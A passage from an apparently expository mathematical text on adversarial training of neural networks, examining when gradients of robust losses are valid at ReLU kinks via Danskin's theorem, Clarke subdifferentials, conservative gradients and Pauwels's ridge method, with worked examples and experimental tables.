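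The error is harmless in this network because φ is flat until the updates push θ left past −1, and from there φ falls. Suppose instead that the score is |δ − θ| + 0.1θ. The attacker's best choice is still δ = θ, so φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−0.1θ)). Its slope at θ = 0 is −0.05, but backpropagation returns +0.45. An update with η = 0.1 moves θ to −0.045 and raises the robust loss from 0.6931 to 0.6954, as does any other learning rate up to 2, by differing amounts. So line 4 of the argument for adversarial training can fail even if the worst perturbation is unique and the attack finds it exactly.

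### What PGD returns near the kink

PGD almost never lands exactly on the kink. The first network has score |δ − θ|. With θ = 0.25, a starting point of δ = −0.58 and steps of 0.1, PGD reaches 0.22 after eight steps, overshoots to 0.32 on the ninth, and then alternates between the two. At both points the loss is within 0.035 of the maximum, but the θ-gradient is −0.493 if PGD stops after 20 steps and +0.483 if it stops after 21. Smaller steps bring the loss closer to the maximum, but the θ-gradient stays close to −0.5 or +0.5, while the gradient of φ is zero.

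Over many random starts the two signs are about equally common, so their average is close to the correct value of zero. For the tilted network, the average at θ = 0 is close to the true slope of −0.05. The kink then mostly adds noise to training, which may partly explain why ReLU networks train as well as they do.

The errors cancel only because the ridge is symmetric. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 to the left of the ridge and 1.5 to the right. The θ-gradients on the two sides are then −0.5 and +1.5. PGD uses only the sign of the input gradient, so it still ends up on each side about half the time, and the average θ-gradient is +0.5 even though φ is flat.

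### Clarke's formula for maxima

Frank Clarke's generalised derivative can handle kinks. The Clarke subdifferential of a function at θ consists of all limits of its gradients at nearby points where it has a gradient, together with all weighted averages of these limits. For both |θ| and −|θ| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Pauwels (2023), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, gives Clarke's formula for a maximum in this form:

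∂ᶜφ(θ) ⊆ conv { u ∈ ∂ᶜ_θ g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S*(θ) }

where ∂ᶜ is the Clarke subdifferential and the subscript θ means that δ stays fixed. The formula is only an inclusion, so the right-hand side may contain vectors that have nothing to do with φ. Pauwels illustrates this with the function −|θ − δ|. Its maximum over δ is zero for every θ, but the right-hand side is the whole interval from −1 to 1.

For the tilted network at θ = 0, the left-hand side contains only −0.05, while the right-hand side is the interval from −0.55 to 0.45. Because that interval contains zero, a trainer who used the right-hand side to test for stationary points would stop there, even though φ has a nonzero slope.

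Even the inclusion needs a further condition, which this short form leaves out. Let g(θ, δ) = max(0, θ − |δ − 2θ|), which a few ReLU units can compute, with δ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, the loss and its slope in θ are zero for every fixed δ, so the right-hand side contains only zero. But for small positive θ, the attacker can choose δ = 2θ and get a loss of θ. Near θ = 0 the robust loss is therefore max(0, θ), and its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from 0 to 1. Repairing the formula requires adding to the right-hand side, at each maximiser, the limits of slopes at nearby pairs (θ, δ).

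The two sides are equal if g is regular in θ and the slopes for fixed δ already include those limits. A function is regular at a point if its one-sided slope in every direction h equals the largest value of h · v over all v in its Clarke subdifferential. At zero, |θ| has slope 1 in both directions and the largest value is also 1, so it is regular. The function −|θ| has slope −1 in both directions, but the largest value is still 1, so it is not regular. Convex functions are regular, and so are functions with a Lipschitz gradient, as Pauwels notes. For a loss that meets Danskin's assumptions, the right-hand side is the convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers, and the largest slope over this hull is the slope that Danskin's theorem gives.

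Pauwels uses a different formula, which differentiates in θ and δ together and keeps only the vectors whose δ-part is zero. For |δ − θ| at δ = θ, the joint gradients on the two sides of the ridge are (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). The only average of these with a zero δ-part is (0, 0), so the formula gives the correct slope. He proves that the formula yields a conservative gradient for definable functions. However, ordinary backpropagation at a fixed perturbation does not follow this formula.

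### A proof that claims to cover ReLU networks

*MMA Training* applies the directional form of Danskin's theorem to ReLU networks. Its aim is to enlarge the margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. According to the paper, if this shortest perturbation δ* is unique, then lowering the loss at δ* is guaranteed to increase the margin, even in a ReLU network. The proof sketch checks only the first three of the four conditions in Yu's version of the theorem:

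| Condition in Yu's theorem | Argument in *MMA Training* | Network with score h above |
|---|---|---|
| S is compact | a norm ball is compact | holds |
| For each fixed δ, the loss along the chosen direction is the integral of its slope | the loss is piecewise Lipschitz | holds |
| The loss is upper semicontinuous in δ | the loss is continuous | holds |
| The slope along the direction is upper semicontinuous in δ and the distance moved together | none | fails |

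The last condition means that the slope at a maximiser may exceed the slopes at nearby points but may not be clearly below them. The example violates this condition in the direction of increasing θ. At δ = θ the slope of the loss is −1/2, because θ moves away from the top of the ridge. For any δ slightly larger than θ, the slope is close to +1/2, because θ moves towards the top. Yu's formula would therefore make φ fall at rate 1/2 in both directions, but φ is flat. For the tilted network at θ = 0, the formula predicts that φ falls at rate 0.45 to the left, but φ rises at rate 0.05.

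The claim about margins fails too. Let the network misclassify an input whenever

L(δ, θ) = δ₁ − 1 + 0.1θ − |δ₂ − θ|

is zero or more, and measure a perturbation by its largest coordinate. At θ = 0 the shortest perturbation that changes the answer is (1, 0), and it is unique, so the margin is 1. If θ moves to 0.1, the loss at (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.09. But now the perturbation (0.99, 0.1) changes the answer, so the margin has shrunk to 0.99.

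The claim holds for short enough steps if the loss is smooth near δ* and the step follows the negative gradient. Ding and colleagues also had trouble with kinks in practice. The loss in their theory takes a maximum over the wrong classes, and they found its gradients unstable, so they replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation but kept the ReLU units.

### What smooth activations restore

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function removes the kinks. Softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αz)), approaches ReLU as α grows, and its slope at zero is always 1/2. If the network uses such units without max-pooling and the loss function is smooth, the gradient of the loss is jointly continuous in θ and δ. Danskin's theorem then holds as stated, Clarke's formula becomes an equality, and the gradient in θ at a unique maximiser is the gradient of φ. Under further assumptions, *MMA Training* shows that the gradient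 of the margin is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at the shortest perturbation.

In the first example, softplus leaves the maximiser at δ = θ and keeps φ flat for θ between −1 and 1. The table gives the θ-gradient for θ = 0.25, where the correct value is 0:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Gradient at the exact maximiser | Gradient at δ = 0.22, from PGD | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
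| ReLU, slope 0 at zero | infinite | 0.5 | −0.493 | 0 |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 0 | −0.193 | 0.05 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.069 | 0.14 |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.003 | 1.39 |

Every softplus network gives the correct gradient if the attack is exact. With an inexact attack, the error in the gradient shrinks as the activation becomes smoother. But a very smooth activation also changes what the network computes, and with α = 1 the score can no longer get close to zero.

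A proof for softplus therefore does not carry over to ReLU by letting α grow. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) makes this precise for ordinary training, using one ReLU unit with a squared loss. For an input and target of 1, moving the parameters a distance of 0.028 across the kink changes the gradient by 1.39, and moving them a tenth as far changes it by 1.41. The change does not shrink with the distance, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant. Katende also proves that for any family of smooth activations that approaches ReLU, with slopes no larger than 1, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient grows without limit.

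The note asserts without proof that training cannot avoid crossing kinks. It proposes a bound on the generalised derivative of the update step as a substitute for smoothness. For ReLU networks, this bound works only in regions away from the kinks, so it does not cover the crossings either.

Even with smooth activations, several perturbations can tie for the maximum, PGD is inexact, and a step can be too long.

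### Smooth activations in experiments

Xie, Tan and colleagues argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that ReLU weakens adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 with a one-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. In their first experiment, they kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of softplus with α = 10 in backpropagation.

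| Where backpropagation used the softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the parameter update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The third row bears most directly on the measure-zero argument, because only the gradient for the parameters changed. Robustness improved, and the training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.59. The softplus slope differs from the ReLU slope by more than 0.01 whenever z is within about 0.46 of zero, so the experiment suggests that gradients near the kinks matter, whether or not training hits a kink exactly. It does not show that the ReLU gradients were wrong, since the modified gradient could have helped for other reasons, such as letting some signal through units that are switched off.

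Using softplus in the network as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%, and SiLU, which computes z times the logistic function of z, raised it to 42.3%. To test whether the gain came from the non-zero outputs for negative z, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth activation that is exactly zero there, and accuracy still reached 40.3%. They also raised the shape parameter of two other activations, ELU and CELU, from 1 to 2. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points with ELU, which acquired a kink, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, which stayed smooth. This is good evidence that kinks did harm in their setting, though the ResNet-50 was still not fully smooth because it keeps one max-pooling layer.

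Results on CIFAR-10 are much less consistent. Xie and colleagues themselves found that softplus gained 2.3 points but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, even on the training set. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), SiLU gained 0.8 points, or 1.13 with additional unlabelled images. The other smooth activations showed no consistent benefit, and the paper concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice".

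The training setup seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared activations using suitable weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It found that smooth activations mostly did no better than ReLU under basic adversarial training, but that SiLU brought a meaningful gain under more advanced training methods. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) found that CELU beat ReLU on both clean and attacked images when PGD used many steps.

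Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, offer a different explanation, which is that most smooth activations are too smooth. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with versions of softplus and SiLU of adjustable sharpness, and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
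|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Softplus, tuned | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| SiLU, tuned | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Ordinary SiLU did worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone is not enough. Robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and the peak stayed in that range for a wider network, two other training methods and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and compared tuned activations with untuned ones, which probably overstates the gain of about three points. But the whole gain is unlikely to be luck, because the peak stayed in the same range across these experiments.

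Their explanation for the peak is less well supported. They argue that the best activations make the loss flatter in parameter space, but they measured this flatness on networks trained normally, not adversarially.

If the peak is real, the activations that perform best tend to have weaker convergence guarantees. Their largest second derivative is 14 times that of ordinary SiLU, and sharper activations generally raise the constant ℓ in the theorem for inexact attacks, which weakens its guarantee for the same attack error. Softplus with a largest second derivative of 7 has α = 28 and already closely imitates ReLU, though Danskin's theorem still holds for it.

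## Generalised derivatives that cover ReLU networks

Danskin's theorem needs a smooth loss, and Clarke's formula for a maximum can return vectors unrelated to the robust loss φ. A newer generalised derivative, the conservative gradient, can handle both ReLU units and maxima. Its inventors first asked what training software computes when it differentiates a network at a kink, without considering an attacker.

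### What software returns at a kink

Automatic differentiation is the technique behind backpropagation. The software breaks a program into elementary operations, looks up a derivative for each one and combines them with the chain rule. If every operation is smooth, the result is the gradient. With ReLU, the result depends on how the programmer wrote the function. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, demonstrated this in TensorFlow, a widely used software library:

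| Program | Function it computes | Derivative returned at t = 0 | Clarke subdifferential at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(t) | max(0, t) | 0 | interval from 0 to 1 |
| relu(−t) + t | max(0, t) | 1 | interval from 0 to 1 |
| average of these two programs | max(0, t) | 1/2 | interval from 0 to 1 |
| relu(−t) + t − relu(t) | 0 | 1 | only 0 |
| t − [relu(−t) + t − relu(t)] | t | 0 | only 1 |

The software returns different slopes for the three versions of ReLU, but all of these slopes lie in the Clarke subdifferential. The last two results lie outside it: the software returns a derivative of 1 for the program that always outputs zero, and 0 for the program that returns its input unchanged. Gradient descent on the second of these programs, started at t = 0, would never move, although the function has slope 1. Bolte and Pauwels call such a point an artificial critical point. Adding multiples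 of the zero program can make the software return any derivative for any function at a chosen point, so no useful rule that depends on the function alone, as Clarke's does, can cover everything the software returns.

Bolte and Pauwels found, in an experiment with random weights and no biases, that some small networks quite often apply ReLU to exactly zero, so we cannot assume that training never reaches such points. If all units in one layer are off, the next layer receives only zeros. With two units per layer, each layer has a one-in-four chance of switching off, so a ten-layer network applies ReLU to zero somewhere with a probability of about 92%. With ten units per layer, the probability is about 0.9%. When a layer is off, the network's output is constant near those weights, so its gradient is zero. The ordinary chain rule cannot produce this gradient because it needs the derivative of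 ReLU at zero, which does not exist.

### Conservative gradients

The repair comes from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019). Instead of asking which vectors are right at each point, it asks which vectors give the right total along every path. Let f be a locally Lipschitz function, and let D assign a set of vectors D(θ) to each θ. D is a conservative gradient of f if, along every path θ(t) of finite length,

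d/dt f(θ(t)) = v · θ′(t)  for every v in D(θ(t))

at almost every time t. Integrating the right-hand side then recovers the change in f, whichever vectors one picks along the way. D must also be locally bounded, and limits of its vectors at nearby points must belong to it.

For the zero program, let D(0) contain 0 and 1, and let D(t) contain only 0 everywhere else. D is conservative because the wrong slope of 1 never changes the integral along a path. A path moving through zero is there only for an instant, and a path resting at zero has no speed, so the slope is multiplied by zero. With two parameters, D may contain wrong vectors along a whole line, but only if they are perpendicular to it. For example, a conservative gradient of the zero function may contain (5, 0) all along the line θ₁ = 0, but not (0, 5), because a path travelling along the line would add that vector's error to the integral.

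This weaker requirement restores the rules of calculus. If D₁ and D₂ are conservative gradients of two functions, adding their vectors gives a conservative gradient of the sum, and a similar rule holds for compositions. Automatic differentiation therefore returns an element of a conservative gradient whenever the derivative it uses for each elementary operation is conservative. Clarke subdifferentials can't be added this way. In the zero program, at t = 0, 1 is a Clarke slope of relu(−t) + t and 0 is a Clarke slope of −relu(t), but their sum, 1, is not a Clarke slope of the zero function.

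The errors are also rare, because a conservative gradient equals the true gradient almost everywhere. Its convex hull contains the Clarke subdifferential at every point, so it contains zero at every local minimum, though it may contain zero at other points too.

For ordinary training, Bolte and Pauwels proved that stochastic gradient descent with backpropagation approaches points where the convex hull of the averaged conservative gradient contains zero. The weights must stay bounded, and the learning rates must shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the number of updates, but still sum to infinity. In their 2020 paper, they also showed that a run from a random starting point avoids the artificial critical points with probability one.

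### Why ordinary networks are definable

The convergence theorem also assumes that the loss is definable, which rules out functions with infinitely much detail. A definable set belongs to a class with the following properties:

- Unions, intersections, complements and projections of sets in the class are also in the class.
- The class contains the solution sets of polynomial equations.
- Every set in the class that lies on a line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

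A function is definable if its graph is in the class. The sine function on the whole real line is not definable, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros.

ReLU is definable in the simplest such class, which uses only polynomial equations and inequalities, because its graph consists of two half-lines. Cross-entropy, SiLU and softplus need a larger class that includes the exponential function, and GELU needs a larger class still. A survey table in *Deep learning as the disciplined construction of tame objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) lists the class needed for each common activation and loss. Sums, products and compositions of definable functions in the same class stay in it, so a network built from these parts is also definable. The main exception that Bareilles and colleagues mention is the solution of a differential equation, which may fall outside the class.

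Taking a maximum also preserves definability, so if the loss and S are definable, the robust loss and the set of maximisers are too. A perturbation δ in S is a maximiser at θ if no other perturbation in S gives a higher loss. This condition uses only the loss and S, and the projection rule allows conditions that quantify over all perturbations in S.

Unlike weak convexity, definability allows downward kinks, such as the one in −relu(z). Definable curves are also smooth except at finitely many points, and Pauwels's theorem for maxima depends on this.

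### The condition on the perturbation's gradient

Pauwels considers a function F(θ, δ) that is definable and locally Lipschitz, and whose maximisers exist and stay within a bounded region as θ varies locally. Write φ(θ) for its maximum over δ, and ∂ᶜF for the Clarke subdifferential in θ and δ together. He proved that

D(θ) = conv { u : (u, 0) ∈ ∂ᶜF(θ, δ) for some maximiser δ at θ }

is a conservative gradient of φ. The zero means that the part of the vector belonging to δ must vanish.

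The function F = −|θ − δ| has a maximum over δ of 0 for every θ. At δ = θ, its joint subdifferential consists of the vectors (t, −t) with t from −1 to 1. Only (0, 0) has a zero δ-component, so the formula gives the correct slope, 0.

The proof shows where the condition comes from. Move θ along a definable path and choose a maximiser δ(t) at each time. Because everything is definable, one can choose these maximisers so that they move smoothly except for finitely many jumps. φ is continuous across a jump, and between jumps the chain rule gives

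d/dt φ(θ(t)) = u · θ′(t) + v · δ′(t)

for any (u, v) in the joint subdifferential. If v = 0, the second term disappears and u alone gives the slope of φ. In Danskin's setting this happens automatically at a maximiser inside S. At a kink it does not.

This accounts for the error in the previous section's tilted network, whose score is |δ − θ| + 0.1θ. At θ = 0, backpropagation returns a θ-gradient of 0.45, but the true slope is −0.05. The same backward pass gives a δ-gradient of −0.5. Since the maximiser moves at the same speed as θ, the omitted term is also −0.5, and adding it to 0.45 gives the true slope. Averaging the joint gradients from the two sides of the ridge, (0.45, −0.5) and (−0.55, 0.5), gives (−0.05, 0), which meets the condition and has the correct slope.

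### The ridge method

Pauwels applies this formula in an algorithm that he calls the ridge method. Each update has three steps:

1. Find a perturbation δₖ that maximises F at θₖ exactly.
2. Find a vector uₖ such that (uₖ, 0) is in the joint Clarke subdifferential at (θₖ, δₖ).
3. Set θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖuₖ.

The step sizes αₖ must tend to zero, but their sum must be infinite. If the iterates stay bounded, the values φ(θₖ) converge, and D contains zero at every point that the iterates keep returning to. Pauwels describes his results as "only qualitative", and they include no bound on the number of updates.

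Boundedness is a restrictive assumption with cross-entropy, because the loss can keep falling as the weights grow. In the tilted network, φ falls towards zero as θ goes to infinity, and θ grows without bound when the ridge method starts from θ = 0.

The proof works even if φ rises at some updates. It compares the iterates with a point that moves continuously with velocity −v, where v is in D(θ). The chain rule for conservative gradients gives dφ/dt = v · (−v) = −‖v‖², so φ falls at almost every time unless the point is at rest. The iterates follow such paths more and more closely as the step sizes shrink. Definability also ensures that φ takes only finitely many values at points where D contains zero, which lets Pauwels rule out iterates that drift forever between stationary points with different values of φ.

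A single update can still raise φ. Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré (2026), in *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness*, note that the slope of a function in direction h lies between the smallest and largest values of h · v over its conservative gradient. Therefore −u is a descent direction if u has a positive dot product with every vector in D(θ). The same kind of test applies to tied perturbations in a smooth loss, but here D may contain spurious vectors, so a step can fail the test and still lower φ.

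The convex hull in the formula is necessary. In one of Pauwels's examples, φ(θ) = |θ| near zero and the only vectors u at the minimum are 1 and −1, so their average, zero, is included only when the convex hull is taken. With p parameters, confirming that a point is stationary may take as many as p + 1 maximisers.

### Spurious values, and a function on which the method stalls

Even with the zero condition, D can contain wrong vectors at isolated points. One of Pauwels's examples, restricted to θ and δ between −1 and 1, is

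F(θ, δ) = −δ|θ| + min(0, δ)

The maximum over δ is 0 for every θ, so φ is flat. At θ = 0, every δ from 0 to 1 is a maximiser. Near any such point with δ > 0, F is −δ|θ|, which has slope δ in θ when θ < 0, slope −δ when θ > 0, and no slope in δ at θ = 0. All these vectors pass the test, so D(0) is the interval from −1 to 1. At every other θ strictly between −1 and 1, the only maximiser is δ = 0 and the formula correctly gives 0.

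Spurious values arise even though F is concave in δ. If one adds 0.1θ to F, φ has slope 0.1 everywhere, but D(0) still contains zero, so the ridge method may stop at θ = 0, though only if it lands there. Bolte and colleagues show that bounded runs with shrinking steps approach Clarke-stationary points of φ for almost every starting point and all but finitely many scalings of the step sizes.

Without definability, the wrong vectors can appear everywhere. Pauwels starts with a square of side 1, divides it into 16 smaller squares, keeps four of them and repeats this inside each square that remains. He places the four so that the limiting set C has a point above every θ between 0 and 1. Then he takes

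F(θ, δ) = θ − 2 · (distance from (θ, δ) to C)

The attacker can always reach C, so φ(θ) = θ, which has slope 1. But C is so finely broken up that, at each of its points, the Clarke subdifferential of the distance is the whole unit disc. The joint subdifferential of F is therefore a disc of radius 2 around (1, 0), and every u from −1 to 3 satisfies the zero condition. That range includes 0, so the ridge method can stall at any θ between 0 and 1.

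As θ moves from 0 to 1, the maximiser jumps so much that it travels an infinite total distance. The proof then fails because there is no smooth choice of δ(t) to put into the chain rule. Ties are not the cause, since the maximiser is unique for all but countably many θ. A network built from the usual activations cannot compute this function, because such a network is definable.

### Whether adversarial training is an instance

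Pauwels lists adversarial training as an application of his results. The min-max problem satisfies their assumptions because a ReLU network with cross-entropy is definable and locally Lipschitz, and the perturbation set S is bounded.

One detail needs care, because his theorem takes the maximum over all δ, not over a ball. One can remove the constraint with a penalty. Write Π(δ) for the nearest point of S and let

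F(θ, δ) = g(θ, Π(δ)) − ‖δ − Π(δ)‖

Moving δ outside S now only lowers F, so F has the same maximum and the same maximisers as g has on S. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel, δ is at its upper limit, and the loss would keep rising at rate v beyond it. The joint gradient of F is (u, v) just inside the limit and (u, −1) just outside. A weighted average of the two is (u, 0), so u passes the test.

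Bolte and colleagues prove a general version of the theorem that handles constraints directly. For a fixed ball, a vector normal to the ball must cancel the δ-part of the gradient. For a box, the δ-part must be zero for every pixel value strictly between its limits and may only point outwards for those at a limit.

If the network is smooth, every exact maximiser meets this condition, and the usual θ-gradient is valid. Danskin's theorem already covers that case and gives a stronger result, because its formula contains no spurious vectors. For smooth losses, the new theorem extends Danskin's when the attacker's limits depend on θ. Its formula then includes a term for how the limits change with θ, and it can produce spurious values even though every function involved is smooth. In one example, the optimal value is constant, but the formula gives a slope of 1 at θ = 0.

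For a ReLU network, the usual θ-gradient can fail the test. Suppose the worst perturbation is unique and lies strictly inside the box, and therefore on a kink. If the δ-gradient of any piece meeting there were zero, convexity would make the loss at least as high throughout that piece, and the maximiser would not be unique. So if backpropagation returns the gradient of a single piece, its δ-part cannot be zero. Pauwels allows automatic differentiation in place of Clarke's subdifferential, but his theorem still requires averaging the possible outputs so that the δ-part is zero, which a single backward pass does not do.

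The consequences can be as bad as in the fractal example, with just one ReLU. Let the score for the correct label be

h(θ, δ) = 2 max(0, δ − θ) − δ

with δ between −1 and 1 and loss log(1 + exp(−h)). For θ in the same interval, the lowest score is −θ, at the unique maximiser δ = θ. The robust loss is log(1 + exp(θ)), which rises with θ. But if the software uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero, it treats the ReLU as switched off, and the θ-gradient at the exact maximiser is zero for every θ strictly between −1 and 1. Training with a perfect attack therefore never moves from θ = 0, where φ is 0.693, although φ is only 0.313 at θ = −1.

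The error is visible in the joint gradient, which backpropagation computes as (0, 0.5) at θ = 0. This value fails the zero condition. The gradient on the other side of the kink is (1, −0.5), and the average of the two is (0.5, 0). A ridge step of size 0.1 moves θ to −0.05 and lowers φ to 0.668.

PGD usually stops slightly to one side of the kink, so the θ-gradient in this network is close to 0 on some runs and close to 1 on others. If the two are equally common, their average is again about 0.5, and training starts to move because PGD misses the kink. This does not always work, because equal weights may not satisfy the zero condition. In the lopsided example from the previous section, φ is flat, but equal weights on the θ-gradients of −0.5 and +1.5 give 0.5 instead of 0. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 cancel both the δ-gradients and the θ-gradients.

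A trainer could look for such weights by sampling gradients around the worst perturbation and solving a small quadratic problem, as Danskin's Descent Direction does for tied perturbations. This could take a lot of computation, because cancelling the δ-part may require as many as n + 1 gradients when n pixel values are strictly between their limits. For a single CIFAR-10 image, that is up to 3,073 gradients, each as long as θ. If most pixel values are at their limits, far fewer may be enough.

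A trainer who could do this would have a convergence guarantee. The 2019 theorem of Bolte and Pauwels covers the average of any finite number of definable functions with definable conservative gradients, and the robust losses on the training images are such functions. Combined with Pauwels's formula, the theorem implies that adversarial training of a ReLU network with random batches approaches stationary points of the average robust loss. This requires an exact attack, θ-gradients that all satisfy the zero condition, weights that stay bounded, and learning rates that shrink as in ordinary training. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate or a bound on the final robust loss.

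### Differentiating the attack, and finite attack sets

Another way to account for the movement of δ is to backpropagate through the attack, including its projections onto S. If S is a box, the projection is clipping, which can be built from ReLUs. For other sets with flat sides, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (Yang, Gu and Yuan, 2026) proves that a matrix that is easy to compute is a valid conservative derivative of the projection.

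This does not make the whole of PGD differentiable in the conservative sense. The theory requires every operation to be locally Lipschitz, but the sign function in each PGD step is discontinuous, and so is the input gradient of a ReLU network. A smooth network attacked with plain gradient steps meets the requirement. Differentiating through the attack then gives a valid derivative of the loss at the perturbation the attack reaches, but that loss may be well below φ.

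The zero condition is unnecessary if the attacker can choose only from a finite list, such as a fixed set of word replacements. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, studied continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces, with almost no restriction on the shape of the regions where each piece applies. At each point, the gradient of the piece that applies there is an element of a conservative gradient, even if the function is not definable. The maximum over a finite list of attacks on a ReLU network is such a function, so the usual θ-gradient at an exact maximiser is valid. This works because the attacker can only switch between listed attacks as θ changes, and cannot adjust an attack continuously.

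Digital images also give the attacker a finite list. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value can move at most eight steps up or down, which gives it at most 17 options. But this does not solve the problem for the network with one ReLU. If δ can take only evenly spaced values, the robust loss becomes a staircase. Between two neighbouring values of δ, it is flat for half the distance and then rises about twice as steeply as before. The theory correctly gives a θ-gradient of zero on the flat parts, so training stops there, even though the loss still falls over the staircase as a whole.

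## Unbounded attacks and singular losses

Danskin's theorem, Clarke's formula and the ridge method all require a worst perturbation to exist. One always exists if S is compact and the loss is continuous in δ. But some training methods allow perturbations of any size, sometimes with a penalty for larger ones, and some losses become infinite or discontinuous even when S is an ordinary box.

### What compactness secures

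Let the attacker choose any real number δ, and let

g(θ, δ) = sigmoid(θδ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θδ))

This loss has derivatives of every order and stays between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 it is 1/2 for every δ. At any other θ, the attacker can bring it as close to 1 as they like by making θδ large, but no δ gives exactly 1. The robust loss φ must therefore be defined as the supremum over δ, the smallest number that g never exceeds. It is 1/2 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser and the gradient in θ is δ/4, so the supremum of the slopes in Danskin's formula is infinite.

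Limiting δ to the interval from −R to R makes the theorem apply again. The robust loss becomes sigmoid(R|θ|), which is continuous and initially rises at rate R/4 as θ moves away from zero in either direction. At θ = 0.01 it is 0.731 for R = 100 and 0.99995 for R = 1,000. The kink at zero gets steeper as R grows, but becomes a jump only when δ is unbounded.

With logistic loss, an unbounded attacker can make the loss of any linear classifier with nonzero weights arbitrarily large. The only linear classifier with a finite robust loss, log 2, is the one with zero weights, whose output doesn't depend on its input.

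Having a maximiser at every θ is not enough either. Let

g(θ, δ) = 2θδ / (1 + θ²δ²)

For θ ≠ 0, the maximum φ(θ) is 1, attained at δ = 1/θ. At θ = 0, the loss is 0 for every δ, so φ(0) = 0. φ therefore jumps at θ = 0 even though a maximiser always exists, because the maximiser 1/θ diverges as θ approaches 0. The proof of Danskin's theorem rules this out by using compactness to obtain a convergent sequence of maximisers.

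It is also enough to assume the weaker condition that, near any given θ₀, every θ has a maximiser within a fixed distance R of zero. Near θ₀, φ is then also the maximum over the closed ball of radius R around zero, which is compact. Pauwels assumes a condition of this kind for the ridge method. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) gives a version for any metric space. This version requires that a maximiser exists for every θ near θ₀, that any sequence of maximisers for values of θ approaching θ₀ has a subsequence converging to a maximiser at θ₀, and that the gradients converge along that subsequence.

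Danskin's theorem needs compactness or some similar condition even when approximate maximisers replace exact ones. Approximate maximisers exist whenever φ is finite, so they exist at every θ in the sigmoid example, yet φ still jumps. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a form of the theorem with approximate maximisers, but still assumes a compact set.

### Attacks limited by a penalty

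Instead of setting a limit, one can charge the attacker for distance. The penalised robust loss is

φ_γ(θ) = sup over δ of { g(θ, δ) − γ c(δ) }

where c(δ) is the cost of a perturbation, such as its squared length, and γ is the price. The attacker may choose any δ, but a large one is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than it costs.

Take a single input x = 0 with target y = 1, the prediction θ(x + δ), the squared loss and the cost δ². The attacker maximises

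(θδ − 1)² − γδ² = (θ² − γ)δ² − 2θδ + 1

If θ² is below γ, this is a parabola that opens downwards, with its top at δ = −θ/(γ − θ²), and φ_γ(θ) = γ/(γ − θ²). Otherwise the attacker can raise it without limit. For γ = 2:

| θ | Attacker's best δ | Squared loss | Penalty | φ_γ | Slope of φ_γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.4 | −35 | 2,500 | 2,450 | 50 | 3,500 |
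| √2 or more | none | no limit | no limit | infinite | none |

When θ is between −√2 and √2, the maximiser is unique and locally bounded, so the gradient computed with δ fixed at the maximiser equals the gradient of φ_γ. However, training can still leave this interval: from θ = 1.4, one update with a learning rate of only 0.001 moves θ to −2.1, where the robust loss is infinite.

An attack with a fixed number of steps would hide the problem. At θ = 1.5 the supremum is infinite, but gradient ascent from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 reaches a penalised loss of 31 after 15 steps and 160 after 30. A trainer who stops at either point sees a finite loss and a finite gradient.

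The penalised loss gives an upper bound on the ordinary robust loss. If a perturbation costs at most ρ, then

g(θ, δ) = [g(θ, δ) − γ c(δ)] + γ c(δ) ≤ φ_γ(θ) + γρ

At θ = 1, an attacker limited to |δ| ≤ ε can raise the loss to (1 + ε)², and for γ = 2 the bound is 2 + 2ε². The two are equal at ε = 1, the size of the penalised attacker's best perturbation. At ε = 0.5, the loss is 2.25 and the bound is 2.5.

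### A penalty that makes the attacker's problem concave

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this penalty. They make γ so large that the attacker's problem becomes easy. Their assumptions involve four constants:

- Lθθ limits how fast the θ-gradient of the loss changes as θ moves.
- Lθδ limits how fast the θ-gradient changes as δ moves.
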